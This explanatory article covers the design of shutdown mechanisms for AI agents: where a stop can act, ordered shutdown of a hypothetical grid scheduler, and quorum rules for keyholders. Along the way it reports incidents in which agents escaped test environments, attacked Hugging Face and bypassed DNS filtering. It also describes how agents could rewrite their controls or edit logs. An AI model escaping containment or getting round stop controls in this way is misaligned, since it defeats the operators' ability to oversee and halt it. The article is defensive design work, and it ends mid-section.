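# Designing shutdown mechanisms for powerful AI systems: authorisation, verification and blocked shutdown

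## What a shutdown mechanism must do and the two ways it fails

A shutdown mechanism is the combination of devices, rules and people that lets someone halt an AI system. It can be as simple as a button on a robot or as elaborate as a procedure in which several officials approve an order and several companies carry it out. Shutdown became a practical concern once developers began connecting AI models to tools such as web browsers, payment accounts and control software. A model connected this way is called an AI agent because it carries out actions as well as producing text.

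Halting an agent means either pausing it or shutting it down. An operator can quickly reverse a pause, because the system's state (its memory and half-finished tasks) stays intact. A shutdown ends the system's operation, so restarting it takes a separate decision. A stop order is an instruction to pause or shut down the system, given by someone entitled to do so. A keyholder is a person or body whose approval counts towards a stop order.

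Either kind of stop can itself cause harm, so designers also need to specify a safe state, the condition in which a stopped system, and whatever depends on it, does no further harm. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", but the law professor Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the Act does not define the phrase. One of his examples is a train that was stationary but not in a safe state. In July 2013 an engineer parked the train, which was carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil, on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where a mixture of hand brakes and air brakes held it. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and forty-seven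 people died.

### Why there is no single plug

Pulling the plug can stop a program that runs on one computer, but a developer normally serves a large model from many machines at once, and many customers' agents call the same model. Perez divides an agent into the model and a conventional program that carries out the model's requests. To send an email, for example, the model only produces a request, and the program, which has access to the email account, sends it. The model and the program ordinarily run on servers that belong to different firms. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out the instructions it already has. If the customer shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program elsewhere, and the model continues to answer other customers' agents.

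The program also holds credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to outside services. Stopping the program doesn't undo the messages it has sent, the orders it has placed or the records it has changed on those services. Perez counts at least six places where someone could halt an agent, from the model down to the power supply, and none of them halts everything. But because the program is ordinary software, separate from the model, revoking a credential or cutting a connection works on it whatever the model outputs.

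Some of the difficulty of shutting down a system comes from deliberate design for reliability. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a discussion with officials at the UK Foreign Office, notes that software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious defect and plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of their machines. Customers pay for this reliability, but it also makes a system hard to switch off. The essay adds that people come to depend on a useful system and then have reasons to oppose its removal, which raises the question of who the "we" in its title is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also cites distributed systems and human dependence, along with the problem of detection, when discussing why a simple off switch may not be enough.

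### Two opposite failures

A blocked shutdown is a needed stop that fails or comes too late, whether the cause is people, procedure, a technical fault or the AI system itself. A wrongful stop is one that was unnecessary or was ordered by someone with no right to order it.

Even an escalator can fail in both ways, by running when it should stop or by stopping when it should run. Before dawn on 27 February 2026, at Davis station near Boston, a man named Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator and the steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. As Perez recounts, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had not publicised its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator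 caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's authority responded to McCluskey's death with a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

At least one AI agent has already been wrongfully stopped. In a documented case that Perez cites, a stranger took the display name of an agent's owner and ordered the agent to erase its files, give away its administrator rights and switch itself off. The agent obeyed without checking his identity any further. A rule that the agent should obey only verified orders would have stopped him, but it would also prevent the real owner from shutting the agent down if she had lost her key while it was emptying her bank account.

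A safeguard against one kind of failure generally makes the other more likely. Safeguards against wrongful stops reject some orders, such as those without a second approval, a valid signature or enough evidence. No such filter is perfect, so it will also reject some orders that were needed, and it will delay the ones it accepts. Safeguards against blocked shutdown let more people order a stop, lower the threshold for an alarm, or stop the system whenever contact is lost. Each of these allows more wrongful stops through mistakes and forgeries.

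Reducing one failure tends to increase the other, but a better sensor can reduce both at once. Designers can also make wrongful stops less harmful instead of rarer. For ordinary halts, escalators have a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually, whereas the emergency stop takes effect at once and can pitch people forward. A pause may do the same for an AI system, because an operator who can undo a mistaken stop in a minute can tolerate more of them.

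### An invented case: the regional grid

How much a designer should risk one failure to avoid the other depends on the consequences of each. The following hypothetical case gives details that help in comparing them.

A company runs a regional electricity grid and uses AI agents for scheduling. Every few minutes the agents forecast demand, decide which power stations run and at what output, and trade power with neighbouring regions. The model runs on its developer's servers in two data centres. The programs that connect it to outside systems run on a cloud company's machines and hold credentials for a power-trading platform and for the channel that carries instructions to power stations. Five keyholders can approve a stop: the shift supervisor in the control room, the grid company's head of operations, its head of security, an on-call engineer at the developer, and a duty officer at the energy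 regulator. Human schedulers with older software can take over, but they are slower and cost more.

Suppose a faulty reading leads the agents to load a transmission line beyond its limit, and shutdown is blocked while one keyholder tries to reach two others who are asleep. Or suppose an attacker forges a stop order on the coldest evening of the year, and the human schedulers have to take over when demand is highest. Either event could cause a blackout, so the grid company cannot simply stop the agents whenever it is in doubt, the way a bystander can stop an escalator.

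### The parts of a stop

A stop that works consists of six parts: detect, verify, authorise, execute, confirm and restart.

A person or system first has to notice the danger. This can be hard with agents, because an agent may drift into danger through a series of steps that each look sensible. The grid agents, for example, might shift a little more load onto the same power line in each schedule. The party that notices may also be badly placed to shut the agent down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out onto the open internet and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later.

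Verification establishes whether the alarm is true. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment. Staff attributed it to a familiar condensate problem, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, and its release killed four workers. An alarm gives no protection once people have learned to explain it away, and staff in a grid control room with frequent false alarms would learn to do the same.

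The next step is authorisation, in which the keyholders approve the order and the system checks that the approval is genuine. The person who sees the hazard often lacks the authority to act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to authorise every employee to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. A junior scheduler on the grid's night shift needs a similar way to recommend a shutdown to a keyholder.

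Execution may have to follow a sequence. A chemical plant holds material under heat and pressure, and abruptly cutting the power can cause the release that the operators feared. For the grid, execution means preventing new schedules, dealing with instructions already in the queue and revoking the programs' credentials, while keeping it clear at every power station which instruction applies.

Someone must then confirm that the stop has taken effect and tell the people who asked for it. In 2013 a carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but they saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Perez observes that the EU AI Act sets out who must notify whom about a dangerous system but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped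 running.

Restarting after a shutdown is a separate decision, and aviation has the most developed practice for making it. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The grid company would have to decide in advance who certifies that the agents are fit to resume, and on what evidence.

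The parts up to execution form a chain, so a failure in any one of them is enough to block a stop, and their delays add up. A wrongful stop that begins with a false alarm must also pass verification and authorisation. An extra check therefore makes wrongful stops less likely but blocked stops more likely.

### Perez's four questions

Anyone designing such a chain has to answer the four questions that form the framework of *The Law of Stop*. The first, which Perez calls "technical affordances", is what somebody can stop, at which point, how fast and with what side effects. The second, "interruption authority", is who may stop it and against whose objection. The third, "epistemic triggers", is what evidence is enough to justify a stop, and the fourth, "epistemic standing", is whose knowledge counts. The last two are easy to confuse. In the grid case, a reading above the line's limit is a trigger,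 while standing determines whether a worried engineer at a power station can start the process with a telephone call.

An escalator has a stop button that anyone present can press when they see a hazard, using ordinary common sense. For AI agents, it is disputed how a shutdown should work, who may order it, what evidence justifies it and whose judgement counts. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The technical means clearly existed, but the parties disagreed about whether a government should decide, whether a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards was enough evidence (Anthropic called it narrow and already known), and whose judgement of the models' safety should prevail.

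Perez argues from this that stopping is more an institutional practice than a piece of engineering. His data support this for most kinds of harm, but not for agents.

### What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents

The data come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400, each without access to the other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where their answers differed, Perez applied a procedure he had registered before resolving the full set. A screening step removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213 of the 1,400.

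About 80% of these (972) involved no stop. Only 32 of the 241 stops were real-time technical cut-offs, the closest thing in the record to a kill switch. The rest came from companies' own decisions, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

In 340 of the 972 cases where no stop occurred, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but did not exist. For these, the study recorded whether the missing element was legal or institutional authority to use an existing means, or the technical means itself.

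| Kind of case | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in two different ways. Overall, authority was missing in 506 of them, but for physical harm and for agents the gap was usually technical. Agents were nevertheless stopped more often than simpler systems, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting its own interruption.

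The 80% figure is not a rate of blocked shutdown, because the coding rules do not count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop. For example, a shopping-centre robot that ran into a small child in 2016 is coded as "no stop", although the centre docked its robots within days. Stops that quietly prevent harm are also less likely to be recorded in the database.

The split between authority and technology is even less certain. The two models agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents before their disagreements were resolved. When Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, he overruled them in five. One rule also assigned deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms to the "authority missing" column from the start, and Claude cited that rule in its stated reasons for 331 of the 506 cases there. The breakdown in the table was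 exploratory and not among the hypotheses Perez had registered.

The last row is the one that matters for a system like the grid scheduler, but only 6 of its 30 technical gaps involve software agents, while 15 involve vehicles and 8 involve robots. The study also has no category for wrongful stops, and a catalogue of harms done by AI systems would rarely record a useful system that somebody halted by mistake. The closest count in Perez's article comes from the railways, where one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

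## Choose what to stop, at which layer and in what order

In 30 of the 35 agent incidents where Perez judged that a stop was possible but did not exist, the missing element was technical. The first step in building one is to decide where the stop should act, since an agent depends on equipment and services that belong to several companies. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes each option by its level, its owner and the actions available there. The owner is whoever has technical control at that level, and may not be the company that developed the AI system.

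### Where a stop can act

The table below starts with a single session, meaning one run of an agent on one task, and ends with the electricity supply. Most of the rows correspond to the six sites that Perez lists. The rows for the session, the account and the network link fill gaps between them. The times are rough estimates of how long the technical act takes once the owner has agreed to carry it out.

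| What to stop | Who controls it | Speed | What else stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The customer running the agent | Seconds | Little | Other sessions, and any agents this one started |
| Credentials and tools | The customer, and the service that issued the credential | Seconds to minutes | Anything else using the same credential | The agent, which may retry or find another tool |
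| The program's server | The customer or its cloud company | Minutes | Other software on that server | The model, and copies of the program elsewhere |
| The customer's account for the model | The model's developer or host | Seconds to minutes | All the customer's agents that use the model | The program, with requests it has already sent |
| The model for everyone | The developer and any other hosts | Minutes to hours | Every customer's service built on it | All the customers' programs, and any stolen copy of the model |
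| Network links | The network, cloud or data-centre operator | Seconds to minutes | All traffic on the link, perhaps including the operator's own access | Work on the machines behind the link |
| Chips | The data-centre operator | Minutes | Other work on those chips | The model on other chips |
| Power | The data centre or the electricity company | Minutes, because of batteries and backup generators | Everything in the building | Programs and copies in other buildings |

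None of these stops reverses what the agent has already done to outside systems. The stops in the lower rows affect more bystanders, but operators can use them with less knowledge of what the agent is doing. Revoking a credential requires knowing which one the agent is using, while cutting the power requires knowing only which building it is in.

The action matters as well as the layer. As Feldgoise and colleagues point out, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. But disconnecting one chip will rarely stop a large model, because the software that distributes requests sends the next one to another chip.

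Commercial products concentrate on the upper rows. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports this claim but no independent test of it.

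The chip layer is less developed. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated the readiness of controls that governments could use to halt AI development. They gave a high rating to controls that a data centre imposes on its own equipment, such as switching off chips or limiting the connections between them. They gave a low rating to mechanisms built into the chips, meaning that working prototypes are lacking or important details remain undefined. They also rated software restrictions on computing low, and warned that these may be easier to subvert. The ratings are preliminary estimates by three researchers, but they suggest that a designer today should arrange for data-centre staff to disconnect equipment rather than rely on the chips to do it.

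The list of layers is also incomplete. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to be able to read but not change. Perez counts that store as another place to intervene. Closing it would have stopped the agents from communicating there, whereas halting them one at a time would have required finding about 1,200 agents.

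Where to act therefore depends on the incident. If a malicious customer is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block that customer's address or access. If an agent has escaped from a test environment without its operator noticing, nobody may know which servers it is using, and Feldgoise and colleagues expect the response to need several broader stops at once. They advise finding out where the activity originates and which effective stop would be least disruptive, then who owns that stop and how to reach them. Organisations can do much of this work in advance. The grid company, for instance, can list every credential its agents hold and keep a current telephone number for each owner in the table.

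### Controls the agent cannot alter

Revoking the program's credential works whatever the model writes, because the model acts only through its program. Once the grid company has revoked the credential, a power station rejects the grid model's command to raise the station's output to 300 megawatts (MW), however many times the program sends it. Perez points out that text in which a model resists its own shutdown also has no effect until the program executes it.

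Telling the model to accept a shutdown is a weaker safeguard, because it works only if the model complies. Perez concludes that a stop has to rely on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around. He adds that the agent should not decide whether a valid order applies to it.

This protection depends on the limits on the program. Many agents can write and run code, and an agent with broad permissions on its own server could change the program's settings, start a second copy or search for an unguarded connection. Because such an agent can rewrite the program meant to restrain it, the control has to sit on a different machine, under credentials that the agent does not hold.

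Industrial safety equipment has had this weakness too. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Attackers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers, which shut the plant down when a measurement becomes dangerous. According to Perez, the investigators discovered the software only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI agent that can reach its own stop controls poses the same problem.

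A suitable control for the grid is a gateway, a separate computer that every instruction to a power station must pass through. The grid company keeps the gateway on its own premises and allows only control-room staff to change its settings. The agents can send instructions to it but have no credential to administer it.

### Safe states in machines and chemical plants

Even a stop that the agent cannot prevent may leave the equipment under its control in a dangerous condition. Engineers who build industrial machinery deal with this through IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, which defines three categories of stop:

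- **Category 0** removes the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop cuts power to a saw's motor, and a heavy blade may keep spinning until friction stops it. In a category 1 stop, the motor can brake the blade before the power goes off. A robot arm holding a load might need a category 2 stop, which keeps the power on, because the arm could otherwise drop the load. For an AI agent, pulling the plug resembles category 0 and an orderly shutdown resembles category 1. A pause is closest to category 2, since the system keeps its state and can continue.

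A controlled stop can still begin with one press of a button. ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop, and that the stop override the machine's other functions. The sequence that follows can be complicated, as long as engineers have worked it out beforehand.

In a chemical plant, shutting equipment down in the wrong order can kill people. Some reactions give off heat, so pumps circulate water to cool the reactor. If an operator cuts all the power, the pumps stop but the chemicals keep reacting. The rising temperature speeds up the reaction, and the pressure may burst the vessel. It is safer to shut off the supply of raw material first, keep the cooling running until the reaction has died down, release the remaining pressure through equipment designed for it, and only then turn off the pumps.

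Operators don't have to carry out such a sequence entirely by hand. Perez describes successive layers of protection, starting with the operator's response to an alarm. If that fails, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a predefined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection if the automatic system fails. Stopping still takes work, so under US law a court order that halts an operation because of imminent danger cannot exclude the people needed to end it safely.

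Sometimes the safest course is to continue to a better stopping place. On current British trains, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes. If a passenger pulls it between stations, the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get off. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

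### What a stopped agent leaves behind

An agent's equivalent of heat and pressure is unfinished work. It may have scheduled jobs that a separate timer will start whether or not the agent is running. It may have sent instructions that other machines have accepted but not yet carried out. It may also have started sub-agents, which handle parts of its task in their own sessions and can continue after the session that created them ends. To find all this work, the operator needs a register that the program updates each time an agent schedules a job or starts another agent.

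Half-finished transactions take more thought, because either half may be harmful without the other. If an agent has cancelled one supplier's contract and was about to sign with another, stopping it between the two steps leaves the company with no supplier. Database software avoids this by treating related changes as a unit, so either all of them take effect or none does. Perez notes that many deployed agents have no such safeguard, and an outside company's systems may not offer one. Without it, someone has to complete the second step by hand or undo the first.

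Perez suggests reducing this work by delaying when certain actions become final. A bank could hold a transfer for a few minutes before settling it, and a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable. A stop order that arrives during the delay can then prevent the harm as well as halt the agent. Because delay has its own drawbacks, he would limit it to actions harmful enough to justify waiting, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

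The operator also has to decide what to keep. Logs record what the agent did and which tasks are still open. Investigators can use the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, to run the same model again and study what went wrong. Cutting the power can corrupt logs that are still being saved. Perez recommends keeping essential records where the agent cannot access them, since an agent that can edit its own log can mislead investigators. Of the American proposals he examined, only the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 but not enacted, would require the developer to preserve weights and operating data when a stop is ordered. The bill lists several ways to stop a system but does not set an order for using them.

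The order depends largely on which steps rely on others. Blocking new actions comes first, because otherwise the agent can issue new instructions while staff are cancelling the old ones. Staff can then cancel whatever is pending and settle half-finished transactions. To do this, they need the agent's records and their own access to the outside services. Switching off the servers comes last, after someone has copied the logs.

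### A ladder from throttling to power-off

An operator who isn't sure how serious the problem is can begin with a mild stop and move to a stronger one. The steps below are ordered from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Step | Effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The agent can take fewer actions per minute or spend less | Change the limit back, in seconds |
| Block changes | The agent can read and propose, but not act | Unblock the tools, in seconds |
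| Pause | The program freezes with its memory intact | Resume, after checking that its information is still current |
| Revoke credentials | Outside services refuse the agent | Issue new credentials for each service |
| Shut down | The program ends, or the developer stops serving the model | Decide to restart, and rebuild any memory nobody saved |
| Disconnect | Servers lose their network links | Inspect and reconnect, with other users waiting |
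| Power off | The equipment stops | Restart the equipment; unsaved data is gone |

Only the first three steps are pauses, and even a pause can have consequences that resuming doesn't undo. A grid operator can unfreeze the agents within a minute, but the demand for electricity will have changed in the meantime. Deleting the weights isn't on the ladder because it can't be undone without a copy, and it would destroy evidence while adding little to a shutdown that already works.

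Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, extends the ladder of responses to national emergencies. The mildest class includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, the middle class includes shutting down networks and denying access to computing, and the most severe class includes shutting down power and production. In that last class, he accepts catastrophic collateral damage only if the aim is to prevent an existential outcome. He also warns that losing electricity could affect life-support equipment.

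He also distinguishes between two kinds of incident. When several automated systems interact badly and nobody intended harm, he favours circuit breakers, which trip automatically and are quick to reset, like the rules that halt trading on a falling stock market. Breaking the connection between the systems ends the problem. When an AI system is deliberately working against its operators, he favours measures that people authorise and escalate step by step.

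Climbing the ladder one step at a time gives such a system time, and perhaps a warning, before each stronger step. Gruetzemacher expects that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices, and he would not relax containment until responders had removed the threat. The ladder is a good guide when the fault is ordinary and the operator can see what the agent is doing. If there is evidence that the agent is evading controls, it makes more sense to start at the step that covers everywhere it might have gone, even though a false alarm would then do more harm.

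### OpenAI's partial stop in September 2026

OpenAI used one of the middle steps on its own models in September 2026. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was doing a search task in an environment that was supposed to have no live internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. According to the company's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference is running a trained model to produce output.

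The phrase "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. On either reading, a model could still answer questions without tools, and the pause did not cover OpenAI's less capable models. The company said it would lift the pause only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had made further attempts to break the system. It also said it would not resume training the model involved.

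After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had already made a similar stop, pausing its frontier models in research clusters for certain runs, including those that could execute code. In both cases the company chose what to stop mainly by what the model could do to other systems, so it did not need to turn off its data centres.

The first stop on 20 September went less well. OpenAI had expected the run to halt automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Under OpenAI's procedure, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped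 containment* (2026) says in its headline that the "kill switch failed", which is fair for the automatic stop, although the manual one eventually worked. OpenAI has since added two independent controls and says either would have blocked the connection. These details come from the company's own report.

### Stopping the grid agents in order

Some invented numbers show what an orderly stop would involve for the regional grid. Each schedule covers the next hour in twelve five-minute steps for thirty power stations, so each new schedule leaves 360 instructions waiting at the stations. A faulty reading has led the agents to move load onto a transmission line with a limit of 500 MW. The line carries 470 MW now, and each step will add 10 MW. The agents have also just sold 150 MW to a neighbouring region, with delivery starting in half an hour, but haven't yet told any power station to generate it.

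Suppose someone cuts the power to both of the developer's data centres, including the backup supply. The model stops, and so do the services of everyone else who uses those buildings. The programs on the cloud company's machines keep retrying their requests, their credentials are still valid, and the 360 instructions are still waiting. The line reaches its limit after fifteen minutes and carries 510 MW after twenty. By the end of the hour it would carry 590 MW, unless it failed first. Normally a new schedule would replace the old one within minutes and might correct the error, but now the old one runs to its end. In half an hour the region will also have to deliver 150 MW that nobody has arranged to produce. Cutting the power to the cloud company's machines as well would stop the retries but leave the instructions and the sale in place.

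An ordered stop uses the same facts differently:

1. The control room sets the gateway to refuse new instructions from the agents. Readings from the power stations continue to arrive. This takes about ten seconds.
2. The head of security revokes the agents' credentials, starting with those for the trading platform, which the programs can reach without passing through the gateway. This takes two minutes.
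3. The control room tells all thirty stations to discard the agents' remaining instructions and hold their present output until a human scheduler contacts them. This takes six minutes.
4. Using their own login to the trading platform, staff withdraw the agents' open offers. They then either buy back the 150 MW or instruct a station to generate it, before the half-hour is up.
5. Engineers copy the logs, the list of scheduled jobs and the programs' memory to storage that the agents cannot reach. They then cancel the jobs and shut down the programs, including any sub-agents.
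6. The developer closes the grid company's account and keeps its own logs and the exact version of the model. Its other customers notice nothing.
7. If activity continues after all this, the cloud company disconnects the servers from the network. Cutting their power is the last resort.

Holding every station at its present output is safe only for a while, because demand keeps changing, so the human schedulers must soon take over. The first step, blocking new schedules, is also risky without the third, because the stations keep following their old instructions. This was the main defect of the power cut. The gateway should therefore be set to close automatically only if the stations also discard the instructions they have already received.

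The first three steps take just over eight minutes, and the line passes its limit after twenty. That leaves less than twelve minutes for someone to notice the fault, check that it is real and get approval for the stop.

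## Decide who may order a stop: one operator, two keys or a quorum

The grid company has less than twelve minutes to notice the overloaded line, check the reading and approve a stop. How long approval takes depends on how many of the five keyholders must agree. Designers write this rule, called a quorum, as k-of-n, meaning that approval from any k of the n keyholders is enough. A 1-of-5 rule lets the shift supervisor stop the agents alone, while a 5-of-5 rule leaves them running if even one keyholder doesn't answer the phone.

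### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose that when a stop is needed, each keyholder is reachable and willing to approve it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly i of them approve is the number of ways to pick i people out of n, multiplied by the probability that those people approve and the rest do not. The stop goes ahead if at least k approve, so its probability is a sum:

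$$P(\text{stop succeeds}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Suppose each person independently approves a needed stop with probability p = 0.9. A single operator then succeeds 90% of the time. If two keyholders must both approve, success falls to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Adding a third keyholder while still requiring only two approvals raises it to 97.2%, which is the chance that all three approve (0.729) plus the chance that exactly two do (3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243). Requiring three approvals from five keyholders gives 99.1%.

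The same formula gives the chance of a wrongful stop if p is instead the probability that a keyholder misuses a key or loses it to someone who does. If that probability is 0.01 over a year, the chance of a wrongful stop is 2.97% under 1-of-3, where one misused key is enough, and 0.03% under 2-of-3, where two keys must be misused together within the year.

These figures cover only misuse that happens by coincidence, but people can also plan it. Any k keyholders who collude can force a stop. Blocking a stop takes n − k + 1 refusers, because that leaves fewer than k people to approve it. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so in a group of fixed size, raising k by one means an attacker needs one more colluder to force a stop but one fewer refuser to block one.

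| Rule | Needed stop succeeds | Wrongful stop in a year | Colluders who can force a stop | Refusers who can block one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 90% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 2-of-2 | 81% | 0.01% | 2 | 1 |
| 1-of-3 | 99.9% | 2.97% | 1 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |
| 1-of-5 | 99.999% | 4.9% | 1 | 5 |
| 2-of-5 | 99.95% | 0.1% | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 0.001% | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 59% | Close to zero | 5 | 1 |

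A designer can also choose the rule based on how many corrupt or absent keyholders it must withstand. If one keyholder may be corrupt and two may be asleep, a stop must require at least two keys, and two keyholders must still be available when two are asleep. The smallest rule that meets both conditions is 2-of-4.

### How fast, and how willing?

In the table, 3-of-5 beats 2-of-3 on both kinds of failure, which suggests that a designer could keep adding keyholders until neither failure matters, provided that p, the chance that a keyholder approves before it is too late, stays at 0.9. Someone who answers nine calls out of ten within an hour may answer only six out of ten within five minutes at night. With p = 0.6, the 3-of-5 rule succeeds 68% of the time, while 1-of-5 still succeeds 99%. If p drops below one half, enlarging the group under a majority rule makes a successful stop less likely.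 At p = 0.4, 2-of-3 succeeds 35% of the time and 3-of-5 only 32%.

In the grid case, suppose noticing and checking the fault take five minutes, which leaves less than seven for approval. The control room alerts all five keyholders at once. The shift supervisor approves after one minute, the developer's engineer after four and the head of operations after eight, so only the first two approvals arrive in time. If the control room called people one after another, even the second approval would arrive only after five minutes.

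Keyholders may also be reachable but unwilling to order a stop. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study of unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in to land too fast or otherwise out of position. Pilots are instructed to abandon such a landing and climb away, and they have the controls to do it, but they do so in about 3% of cases. A grid keyholder looking at one odd reading on a cold evening may hesitate in the same way. The five keyholders' hesitation is seldom independent, because they are all looking at the same reading.

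### What the keyholders share

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the messaging service all the keyholders use to approve stops is down when they need it. This multiplies the probability of success given by the formula by 0.98. A 2-of-3 rule drops from 97.2% to 95.3%, and 3-of-5 from 99.1% to 97.2%. Even with a thousand keyholders, any one of whom could stop the agents alone, success would never exceed 98%. Raising that limit requires a separate route for the order, such as a switch in the control room wired directly to the gateway.

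For the same reason, requiring more keys can reduce the risk of misuse only so far. If all five keyholders log in through one identity service, and there is a 0.1% chance in a year that an attacker takes it over, the chance of a wrongful stop under 3-of-5 rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. Requiring a fourth or fifth key barely lowers it.

The 2% is probably too low for an emergency that requires a stop, because overloading a transmission line can black out the telephone masts that the keyholders depend on.

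A design can create a quorum unintentionally. If the grid company, the cloud company and the developer must all act to halt an agent completely, the rule is in effect 3-of-3, which succeeds 73% of the time at p = 0.9. Perez observes that even at a single site, different parties may hold the permissions needed for a lasting stop, so none of them can carry it out alone. The grid company avoids this problem for the most urgent step because it owns the gateway and can close it without asking anyone.

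### Nuclear keys and shared secrets

The best-known form of multi-person control protects nuclear weapons. The US two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon or its critical parts, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. From the 1960s the United States also fitted weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent even a crew in possession of a weapon from arming it without the right code.

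All these measures make it harder to start something without authorisation. If a launch officer falls ill or a code never arrives, the missile stays in its silo, which is almost always the safe outcome. Each key added to an AI system's stop control makes a needed stop less likely, because the agents keep running if a keyholder falls ill or a code goes missing. The nuclear arrangement is a better model for deciding to restart the system than for deciding to stop it.

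Cryptography can enforce a quorum without relying on an official to count the keys. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method, secret sharing, in 1979. In a 2-of-3 quorum, the secret is a number, such as 7, and a straight line is chosen that crosses the vertical axis at that height, such as y = 7 + 3x. The three keyholders receive the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line, so any two keyholders can work out the secret. One point is not enough, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. A larger quorum of k keyholders uses a curve whose equation has k unknown coefficients, so k points determine it and k − 1 do not. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which leaves every possible secret equally likely to anyone with too few points.

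Once two keyholders have combined their shares, whoever did the combining knows the secret and could use it alone next time. Threshold signatures remove this weakness. Each keyholder uses a share to compute part of a digital signature on one particular order, and any k parts combine into a signature that the gateway can check, so nobody ever assembles the key. A gateway could instead count k separate signatures, which would also record who approved the order. With any of these methods, if n − k + 1 of the n keyholders lose their keys or shares, the rest cannot issue an order. A designer who uses one of these methods for stop orders therefore needs a second, independent way to stop the system.

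### Voting sensors in industrial plants

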